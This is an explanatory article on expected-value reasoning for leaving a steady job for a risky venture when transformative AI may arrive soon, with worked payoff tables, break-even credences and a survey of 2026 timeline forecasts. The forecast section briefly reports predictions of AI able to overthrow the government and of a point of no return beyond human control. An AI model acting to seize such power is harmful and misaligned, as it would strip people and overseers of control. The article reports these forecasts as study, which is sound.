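# Expected-value reasoning about leaving a job for a risky venture when transformative AI may come soon

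## The choice between a steady job and a risky venture

A person who leaves a salaried job to found a company, start a research project or change fields gives up a fairly predictable income for something that will probably fail but could turn out very well. Expected-value reasoning compares the two options by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results for each option. The prospect of AI that reshapes the economy within a few years makes this calculation harder, because the value of both the salary and the venture may depend on when that happens.

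The worry has reached general readers. The Substack Post's *Should I give up a stable paycheck to follow my dreams* (2026), the 5 December edition of a digest from the newsletter platform Substack, gives as a reason in its headline that AI will probably eliminate the job within five years anyway. This isn't a decisive argument for leaving, because AI that can do the job in five years may also be able to provide whatever the new company sells. A founder who fails in year four may also have to look for work when employers no longer need the old skills. The prospect of automation can lower the value of both options, so what matters is which one it lowers more.

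Employment data can't yet confirm or refute the premise either. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) discusses figures on firms that had started paying for AI tools. The third that spent the most, about $33 a month per employee, increased headcount by 10.2% over the next two years, mainly in entry-level roles, while the lower spenders showed no significant change. The paper expresses doubt that such small sums caused so much hiring, and treats the early effects on the labour market as ambiguous. The five-year timeline in the headline is a forecast, and the person has to decide how much to believe it.

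### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, where Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who met the definition pictured something far too small, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

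Other writers define transformative AI differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) requires that unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and quotes Karnofsky's wording as if it were equivalent. The two definitions are not quite equivalent, because an economy could change beyond recognition while people still did a tenth of the work. In their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, a volume from a 2025 conference of economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek borrow the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The phrase describes what the machines can do but not how they would affect people's pay.

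*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), separates three events that forecasters often treat as one. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Next, firms put it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. The report focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, but ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so such long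 delays may not recur.

Which stage matters to someone choosing between a job and a venture depends on their plan. An accountant's salary is affected by the later stages, when firms use the systems. Someone who wants to influence how AI companies build those systems has to be in a position to do so before the first stage.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes what an early arrival might look like. In its "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. The paper assigns no probability to either scenario. Even in the extreme scenario, more than four in five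 cognitive workers still have work in 2030, so losing one's role is well short of certain.

### Timelines and credences

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A person's timelines are their credences about when transformative AI will arrive. For example, someone might put 20% on its arriving by the end of 2029, 50% on its arriving by the end of 2035, and 15% on its not arriving this century.

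People often reduce their forecast of when AGI will arrive to one date, usually the median. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a forum post with advice for people whose median for AGI was 2027, considers what a three-year timeline implies. But a median of 2027 leaves half the probability for later years, so a plan that works only if AGI comes by then has at least a 50% chance of failing by the planner's own estimate. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026), written by someone trying to plan a career, makes the opposite complaint, that serious forecasters hedged so carefully that they left nothing to act on. An expected-value calculation needs those hedged probabilities, though. A 30% chance is hard to plan a life around, but it is easy to multiply by a payoff.

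The simplest way to bring timelines into the choice is to fix a period, say five years, and distinguish a short world, in which transformative AI arrives within that period, from a long world, in which it does not. The period needs to be stated because the usual meanings of "short" and "long" have changed. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant roughly 10 to 20 years and "long" meant no sign of AGI for at least 30. Now people with short timelines talk about five years, and many with long timelines talk about 10 or 20.

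### Expected value

The venture will probably fail, but it pays much more than the job if it succeeds. Its prize is what it yields if it succeeds, and its fallback is what the person has if it fails, including the pay from any job they go back to.

Take a small gamble with the same shape. Someone can have $1,000 for certain, or a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of $10,000 and otherwise nothing. The expected value of the ticket is

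0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $0 = $1,000,

so on this measure the two are equal. Raise the prize to $15,000 and the ticket is worth $1,500. Cut the chance to 1 in 20, with the prize back at $10,000, and it is worth $500.

Now suppose that a losing ticket still pays $400. The expected value becomes 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $400 = $1,360. Because the holder gets the $400 fallback nine times out of ten, adding $100 to it raises the expected value by $90, while adding $100 to the prize raises it by only $10. People considering a venture tend to dwell on the prize. That may be reasonable when the prize is large, but the fallback deserves its own estimate.

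The $1,360 figure is an average over many tickets, and no single ticket pays that amount. Most people get only a few chances at a career, which is one reason to treat the result as a guide and not let it settle the decision. Utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person, also need not rise in proportion to dollars, since a second $10,000 usually changes a life less than the first did. Someone for whom that is true would take the sure $1,000 over the original ticket, though the two have the same expected value in dollars.

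### Income, enjoyment and good done for others

Before calculating expected value, a person has to say what they want from the choice. Carl Shulman's *Salary or startup?*, written for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses the example of Sam, a software engineer at Google who is tempted to put savings into a company. Sam could have at least three goals, and the company's ranking depends on which one Sam chooses.

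If Sam wants income to live on, the $120,000 salary is already enough for a nice home and a nice car. If the venture failed, Sam would cut back for a while and then return to engineering. The large payoff from success is attractive, but much of it would go on things Sam hardly needs.

If Sam wants to enjoy life, the company means harder work and the chance to build something of Sam's own. Much of this comes whether or not the company succeeds, so someone who would love the three years of trying can accept much lower odds than someone who would hate them. The dreams in the Substack headline presumably belong under this aim.

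If Sam wants to do good for others, Sam can give the money from a big success to charity, where the tenth donation may vaccinate a tenth child. Sam can then often treat a sure gift of $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of giving $10,000, so the objection about utility largely no longer applies to the gamble above.

The third aim doesn't automatically favour leaving, because a steady job can be the altruistic choice. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes people who take a better-paid job than they otherwise would and donate a large part of the extra income, typically 20 to 50% of their total salary. Most of them work in standard professional jobs.

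Some ventures pay poorly even when they succeed. A programmer who moves into AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, may never match their old salary, and the benefit of success is a lower risk of disaster for everyone. In other ventures, the benefit is partly personal. The same edition of The Substack Post carries an extract from Jacob Witten, a biologist with a rare form of cystic fibrosis who has spent a career looking for a cure. Witten now thinks a childhood ambition to play centre field for the Yankees may have been slightly more achievable than being the one to cure the disease. The search would be hard to justify by expected income, but a cure would mean so much to Witten and other patients that even a very small chance of finding one may be enough to justify it.

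Most people hold all three aims at once, which is fine as long as they value both options in the same terms. A common mistake is to value the venture's success by the good it would do for the world but the job by its salary alone, forgetting that the salary could also fund such good.

### From the startup question to AI timelines

80,000 Hours published Shulman's post in January 2012. Its first readers were mostly in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Brian Tomasik later used the same data to build Reducing Suffering's *Calculator for Expected Utility of Founding a Startup*, and called the post "seminal" in effective altruist circles. He expected differences in risk tolerance to account for most of the variation in users' results.

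80,000 Hours' *Should more altruists consider entrepreneurship?* (2013) continues the discussion by quoting the investor Paul Graham. Managers at big companies had told Graham that they would rather hire a failed founder than someone who had spent the same time at a big company. This is an anecdote from someone who funds founders, but it fits Shulman's account, in which Sam can fail and go back to being an engineer. That account includes no AI deadline, and in it the old job, or one like it, will be available whenever Sam needs it.

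In 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and used the estimate to decide where to give money. Over the next decade, people began to ask what such numbers implied for their own lives. *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* (CyrilB, 2025) put the question to an effective altruism forum in February 2025. Nithin Ravi replied that the prospect of AGI soon shaped their altruistic decisions, but treated the rest of life as a separate matter.

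80,000 Hours (2025) narrowed its whole strategy that year to helping the transition to AGI go well. The forum post *Policy career planning* describes ordinary planning as earning about two "impact points" a year for more than 30 years. If superintelligence is close, it argues, the next one to four years are critical, and there is time for only a few big bets.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, took a less drastic line in 2026, the year the organisation released his new edition of its career guide, rewritten around AI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Your Biggest Lever*). On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd set out three scenarios that differ in when AI becomes able to do AI research by itself (Qureshi, 2026). Each company could then run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, so progress might speed up sharply.

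- The people at the leading AI companies are right. An automated AI researcher exists within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
- The current approach runs out fairly soon, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, potentially for several decades.

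With a five-year period starting in December 2026, the first scenario is probably a short world and the third a long one. The second could be either, so the answer for a person who leans towards it depends a good deal on the period they chose.

Todd describes two opposed ways to plan across the scenarios. One is to act as if the shortest were true, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's effort would matter most. The other is to plan around what a person can do by then. A new college student may not have graduated by 2029, while someone with ten years of government experience might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Todd compromises by planning for a date somewhat later than the shortest scenario, when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of help.

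The idea is sound, but the crossing point is imprecise because where two curves cross depends on the units used to draw them. A person wants to maximise the product of the two curves. Suppose that all arrival years are equally likely, that a person's ability grows 30% a year, and that the good done by a given effort falls 20% for each year that AGI comes later. Planning for a date one year later then multiplies the result by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, a small gain. If ability grows only 20% a year, the factor is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and aiming later reduces the result. Young people usually learn faster, which is why Todd steers them towards the middle scenario and allows established people to concentrate on the first.

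Todd also says that most people should not treat it as "three years or nothing". The advice to give some scenarios extra weight is about doing good for others, where effort may matter more when few people are prepared. Someone seeking income doesn't have that reason to favour the scenario in which transformative AI comes soon, and should weight each scenario by its likelihood and by what money would buy in it.

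## Combining credence, chance of success and payoff

Weighting each scenario by its likelihood takes a table of payoffs and some arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* breaks a decision into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the things a person can choose, which here are keeping the job and leaving for the venture. States are facts outside the person's control that affect how the choice turns out. Here they are the short world and the long world, and in each the venture may succeed or fail. Outcomes are what the person ends up with.

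Calculating expected value requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker decides whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the walker scores being dry and unencumbered at 10, dry but carrying an umbrella at 5, and wet at 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4. Similarly, someone who knows only that success is better than the job and the job is better than failure still has to estimate how large those differences are.

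The choice of unit and zero point doesn't affect which act scores highest, because multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, keeps them in the same order. A person can therefore use any convenient unit, such as years of current pay.

### The running example

In this example, someone with a steady job has an idea for a company. The amounts below are illustrative and measured in years of pay at that job.

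| | Short world | Long world |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the job (J) | 3 | 10 |
| Venture succeeds (V) | 40 | 20 |
| Venture fails (F) | 1 | 8 |

The job provides three more years of pay in the short world, before AI ends it, and the person counts ten years in the long world. Trying the venture costs two years of pay, so a founder who fails has one year of paid work left in the short world and eight in the long one.

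The example assumes that a stake in a successful company gains value when AI starts doing much of the work, so the prize is larger in the short world. This assumption could easily be wrong, and the result depends heavily on it. Counting in years of pay also ignores utility and treats the fortieth year's pay as worth as much as the first.

### The venture's advantage in each world

Let q be the chance that the venture succeeds. In a given world, the venture's expected value is qV + (1 − q)F, and subtracting the value of the job leaves the venture's advantage:

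D = qV + (1 − q)F − J.

With q at 10%, the example gives

D(short) = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 1 − 3 = +1.9

D(long) = 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 − 10 = −0.8.

On average, a person certain of a short world would gain 1.9 years' pay by leaving, while a person certain of a long world would lose 0.8 years' pay.

The same formula is easier to interpret when rearranged:

D = q(V − F) − (J − F).

V − F is how much better success is than failure, and J − F is how much worse off a failed founder is than someone who stayed. In the example, failure costs two years' pay in both worlds (3 − 1 and 10 − 8). Success adds 39 in the short world and 12 in the long one, so leaving is better in the short world only because the prize is bigger. If the prize were 20 in both worlds, D(short) would be −0.1, and the person should keep the job whatever they believe about AI. An early arrival of transformative AI is a reason to leave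 only if the short-world prize exceeds 21.

Anything a person would receive in a given world whether they stayed or left does not affect the comparison. Suppose that in the short world everyone gets a public income worth five years' pay. The entries 3, 40 and 1 become 8, 45 and 6, but D(short) is still +1.9. A disaster that took the same amount from everyone would also leave D(short) unchanged. Predictions of good or bad changes after transformative AI therefore often have no bearing on the choice, unless those changes would affect founders and employees differently.

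### The break-even credence

Let p be the person's credence in the short world. The venture's overall advantage is the average of its advantages in the two worlds, weighted by their probabilities:

p × D(short) + (1 − p) × D(long).

At a credence of 50%, this is 0.5 × 1.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.55, so the person should leave. At 20%, it is 0.2 × 1.9 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.26, so they should stay. The break-even credence, p*, is the value in between at which the sum equals zero. Solving for it gives

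p* = −D(long) / (D(short) − D(long)) = 0.8 / (1.9 + 0.8) ≈ 30%.

Doctors have a version of this formula. In Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease, with no more tests available. B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). Putting in 1.9 for B and 0.8 for H gives 30% again.

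*Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* concludes that, in medical prediction, an analysis with four separate payoffs gives the same decisions as one with a single threshold. Someone who has worked out that their threshold is 30% only needs to know whether their probability is above or below it, and can do without a precise forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

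The threshold doesn't show how much is at stake. At a credence of 35%, leaving is better by about 0.15 years' pay, or less than eight weeks' worth. At 25%, it is worse by a little over six weeks' pay. Someone unsure which of those two credences to hold may find the choice agonising, but on these numbers a mistake would cost them little on average. At 90%, staying would cost them more than a year and a half's pay on average.

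Two worlds are a simplification, and the same method works with more. The newsletter Multiplier, for instance, divides the future into four-year periods to assess a master's degree in public policy. The person then multiplies each period's probability by its advantage and adds up the results.

### When credence matters

The break-even formula gives a usable answer only when D(short) and D(long) have opposite signs. If both are positive, any weighted average of them is positive, so the person should leave regardless of their timelines. If both are negative, they should stay.

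Which case applies depends on q. Setting D to zero in one world and solving gives the chance of success at which job and venture are equal there:

q = (J − F) / (V − F).

The break-even chance of success is 2/39, or 5.1%, in the short world and 2/12, or 16.7%, in the long world. Below 5.1%, the venture is worse than the job in both worlds, and above 16.7% it is better in both. Credence affects the decision only when the chance of success is between those two figures.

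| Chance of success | D(short) | D(long) | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | −1.40 | None: stay |
| 8% | +1.12 | −1.04 | 48% |
| 10% | +1.90 | −0.80 | 30% |
| 12% | +2.68 | −0.56 | 17% |
| 15% | +3.85 | −0.20 | 5% |
| 20% | +5.80 | +0.40 | None: leave |

Small changes in q move the break-even credence a long way. When q rises from 8% to 12%, the break-even credence falls from 48% to 17%, and hardly anyone can tell an 8% chance of success from a 12% one in advance. Near the break-even point of the base case, one extra percentage point of q favors the venture as much as seven extra points of credence in a short world. A person in this range who has spent months reading AI forecasts and a weekend researching the market for their product has probably spent too much of that time on the forecasts.

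When the same choice is best in both worlds, the statistician Jim Savage's sure-thing principle applies. In 1954, he illustrated it with a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would, so he should buy without waiting for the result. Savage thought hardly anyone would dispute the principle, but he also said that it settles a decision "all too seldom", as Pearl (2016) recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle*.

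The principle also requires that the act not change the chances of the two states. Pearl borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the election is for mayor, the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would help the Democrat win. The purchase could then be a good deal after the election, whoever won, but a terrible one before it. The condition holds for most people because one resignation won't change when transformative AI arrives. But someone who leaves to campaign for slower AI development hopes to delay its arrival, and would need one credence for staying and another for leaving.

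Some plans, such as a six-year degree that pays off only after graduation, are better in long worlds than in short ones. The formula for p* is the same, but the person should go ahead only if their credence in a short world is below that threshold.

### What the fallback assumes

The example assumes that a founder who fails can immediately return to work at the old pay. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, a forum post that models a similar choice, makes the same assumption, with the caveat that it "feels optimistic in this economy".

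The result depends heavily on how quickly the person can find work after a failure. Suppose that it takes one more year, so that the fallback drops from 1 to 0 in the short world and from 8 to 7 in the long one. With q still at 10%, D(short) falls to +1.0 and D(long) to −1.7, and the break-even credence rises from 30% to 63%. A person with a credence of 50% should leave if their old employer would take them back the next month, and should stay if they would probably spend a year looking. They can often find out which is true by asking the employer, which is much easier than predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

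### Sprint or invest

In 2026, a first-year university student published a similar calculation for people who want to work on AI safety. One path, the sprint, is to study machine learning full-time and start contributing to research as soon as possible. The other, investing, is to stay in school, build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. The student assumed short and medium timelines were equally likely and scored each path in made-up units of impact.

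| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing has a much higher expected value. Even at 80% credence in short timelines, it leads by 10 to 4.4. Sprinting's expected value is 5 higher than investing's under short timelines and 48 lower under medium ones, so sprinting is better only if credence in short timelines exceeds 48/53, or about 91%. The student finds that much confidence about something so uncertain concerning, and concludes that people should favour the world in which they can have the most effect over the one they think most likely.

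The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the payoff of 50. If that payoff is X instead, the break-even credence is (X − 2) / (X + 3), which is 78% when X is 20, 62% when X is 10, and 50% when X is 7. Below 7, the sprint wins at even odds. The table assumes that, in the same medium-timeline world, a person who invests first achieves 25 times as much as one who sprints. The student says that the numbers are invented and asks readers to try their own, but gives no reason to think that the ratio is nearer to 25 than to 3.

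The table also treats the 50 as certain, but the calculation should include investing's chance of success, as it would for a startup. People who stay in school to build foundations may end up doing something else, or may become no better at research than they would have been anyway. If investing had a 1 in 10 chance of producing 50 and otherwise produced nothing, its expected payoff under medium timelines would be 5. The break-even credence would then be 3/8, or 38%, and at even odds the sprint would have the higher expected payoff, 3.5 compared with 2.5.

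An earlier calculation, in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023), relies less on made-up numbers. It takes its probabilities from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters then gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later and a 9% chance that it already existed, leaving a 91% chance that it did not. If work done after AGI is worthless, a six-year delay keeps 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so the delay is worthwhile if it makes the person a bit more than twice as effective. Someone can at least look for evidence on whether a PhD doubles a researcher's output.

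Lawsen doubts both inputs, because forecasts of this kind are unreliable and work done after AGI probably isn't worth zero, especially under Metaculus's definition of AGI. PhD students also do research while they study, so zero is too low a value for the slower path under short timelines. If that path produced 2 units under short timelines and 10 under medium timelines, the break-even credence would be 73% instead of 62%.

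The startup blog A Smart Bear objects more generally that people rarely know either the risk or the payoff, so they multiply two garbage numbers and get something worse. That is a good reason not to trust a single answer like 25 against 3.5, but a weaker objection to working out how far an input would have to move to change the decision. A student who is unsure whether the 50 should be 30 or 80 can still invest with confidence, because both are well above the tipping point, which is 7 at even odds. If the student thinks it could be anything from 3 to 80, the calculation can't settle the question yet, but it does show which number to look into.

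### Common errors

Many people do the calculation only for the short world. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* quotes Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, who reasons that if AI is about to automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year of college takes a year from an already short career. This reasoning holds if its premise is true, so it belongs in D(short). Deciding whether to drop out also requires D(long) and a probability for each world.

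The shortcut of multiplying p, q and V has the same gap. At a credence of 20%, the running example gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.8. If the person compares this with the job's pay in the short world, weighted in the same way (0.2 × 3 = 0.6), the venture looks better. It would also look better at a credence of 1%, because p appears on both sides and cancels. If they compare it with the job's value across both worlds, which is 8.6, the venture looks far worse. Once the fallback and the long world are included, the venture is worth 8.34, slightly less than the job.

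*The Permanent Grind Class* describes a bolder form of this reasoning among Silicon Valley workers who fear that AI will freeze everyone's class position. According to this account, they are convinced that "even if there's only a small chance it's true", they have just a few years left to earn their way into the elite. A small chance is enough only if the prize is enormous. At a credence of 5%, D(short) would have to be 15.2 to make up for the loss in the long world. With a 10% chance of success, that requires a short-world prize of 173 years' pay, more than four times the prize in the example.

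A person who includes both worlds can still go wrong by using the same chance of success for each. Fast AI progress may help a small team build its product, or it may let any customer build the same product in an afternoon. In a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, which CuencaHighLife reprinted, the 23-year-old founder Yash Kadadi thinks it is only a matter of time before a future GPT model "eats all software" and nobody can build a software company any more. If he is right, q is lower in the short world, which is also where the example has its big prize.

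Averaging q across the worlds doesn't solve the problem, because the same average can favor either choice. If the credence is 50% and the chance of success is 5% in the short world and 15% in the long one, the average is 10%. That matches the base case, where the person should leave, with an advantage of 0.55 years' pay. But D(short) is now −0.05 and D(long) is −0.20, so the job is better in both worlds. If the two chances are swapped, the venture is better by 1.2 years' pay. A founder therefore needs to estimate the company's chance of success separately for fast and slow AI progress.

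Another mistake is to value the job at nothing in the short world. The headline in The Substack Post encourages this mistake, although a job that lasts five more years still provides half of what the example's job provides in the long world. If the person writes 0 for the short-world job and, to be consistent, for the fallback as well, failing seems no worse than staying in that world. D(short) rises from 1.9 to 4.0, and the break-even credence falls from 30% to 17%. Someone with a credence of 20% would then leave when they should stay.

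Zero may be a better estimate for money that arrives much later. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believes that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, has stopped saving for retirement. On that view, a pension has little value, but next year's salary is still useful for expenses such as rent.

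The same risk can also be counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe an example from medicine. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also the harm they want to prevent, so the same event can end up in both the probability and the payoff. An employee makes a similar mistake by cutting the long-world salary from 10 to 8 because AI might arrive within five years, and then multiplying by the probability of a long world, which is by definition one where AI doesn't arrive that soon. With J at 8 and the fallback left at 8, D(long) changes from −0.8 to +1.2, and the venture seems better at any credence.

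Finally, people may count the venture's payoff and forget the pay they give up for it. Without J, the venture's advantage in the example would be +4.9 in the short world and +9.2 in the long one, and almost any venture would pass. Psychologists call the general tendency opportunity cost neglect. In the original experiment, 75% of participants were willing to buy a DVD for $14.99, but only 55% were when reminded that they could keep the money for other purchases. *Opportunity cost neglect* (Maguire, Persson and Tinghög, 2023) pooled 39 such experiments with about 14,000 observations and found a real but small effect of 0.22 standard deviations, or 0.16 without the original studies. A salary is much harder to overlook than $14.99, so the effect on career decisions may be even smaller.

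People are more likely to overlook the less visible losses from leaving a job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* models Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-30s who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety. Each month she searches, she loses income and some of her prospects in her old career. In the model, the search is worth starting only if her applications add expected gains faster than these losses build up. The post treats each application as independent but notes that this probably overstates her chances, since an employer who turns her down may do so for a reason that the next one shares. If 12 applications each had a 5% chance and were independent, she would have a 46% chance of at least one offer. If every employer wanted the same thing and she either had it or didn't, her chance of an offer from all 12 would still be 5%,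 and she would lose income and career prospects throughout the search.

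## The chance that transformative AI arrives before the venture pays

To use the 30% break-even credence, a person needs their own credence that a specific event will happen before a specific date. In the running example, the event is AI ending the old job and doing much of the work in the founder's industry, and the date is December 2031, five years from now.

Two people can agree on the median year for transformative AI but disagree on the chance that it arrives before the venture pays. Suppose both give December 2033 as their median. One thinks that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that begins without it, which implies a 39% chance within five years. The other is sure that it will arrive between December 2031 and December 2035, which implies no chance within five years. On the base-case numbers, the first person should leave and the second should stay.

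### What forecasters predicted in 2026

Many recent forecasts are about AI taking over AI research, since this could speed up all later progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers it slightly less likely. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a date for AI automating AI research and development (R&D).

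Other forecasts are about what might follow. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with the head of the Alignment Research Center about AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about how soon an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert.

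| Forecaster | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI automates AI R&D | By the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can do all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
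| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | Within a year of November 2026 | 1 in 3, if nobody slows down |

Forecasts of AGI vary even more, partly because people define it differently. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) reports that the founder of Google DeepMind uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, describes a panel of experts and skilled forecasters whose median forecast was 2050. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of the evidence that changed other forecasters' estimates in the autumn.

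Forecasts can depend more on how the question is worded than on which expert answers it. Sarma and colleagues discuss a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Even when the definition stayed the same, asking the question differently changed the answers by 10 to 15 years.

None of these events is quite the one in the running example, so a person has to convert the forecasts. Suppose that someone accepts Clark's 60%. They think that if AI automates AI research by the end of 2028, it has a 70% chance of ending their job by December 2031, and otherwise a 10% chance. Their credence in a short world is then

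0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%.

If they replace the 70% with 40% because their employer is slow to adopt anything new, the result is 28%. They should now stay, even though their view of AI research hasn't changed.

Some of the forecasts also assume that nobody slows development. If a person sees a 50% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2031 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past 2031, their overall estimate is 40%.

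For someone moving into AI safety, the relevant event is the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz distinguishes this from the arrival of a capable system. Work to prevent a disaster has to take effect before the point of no return, which could come while most people still have their jobs.

### METR's measurements

Many of these forecasts rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6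 months.

Models do worse at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A job that consists mainly of such judgments may last longer than the time horizons suggest.

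The measurements seem fairly solid for this purpose. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress, which hardly matters to someone planning five years ahead.

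A more serious objection is that the tasks don't resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so real work would be 18 months behind if it followed the same trend. A short world would still be quite possible with that delay. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer. The internal figures are probably the better guide to when an employer will need fewer people.

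### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argued earlier in 2026 that people should have broad timelines for transformative AI, rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts have disagreed for years about when it will arrive, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many people who know as much as they do are wrong. Most of these experts have broad ranges too, but people tend to miss this because each expert is known for a single year.

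Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines. Kokotajlo's distribution at the time, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaked in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divided it by US presidential term:

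- 28% for the current term
- 35% for the next
- 13% for the one after that
- 24% for all later years.

By Kokotajlo's estimates, a planner who treated the next term as certain because it was the most likely would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Ord's argument but gave shorter timelines, with perhaps a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI R&D within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, largely because their efforts may make more difference there, even though half of his probability lies beyond five years.

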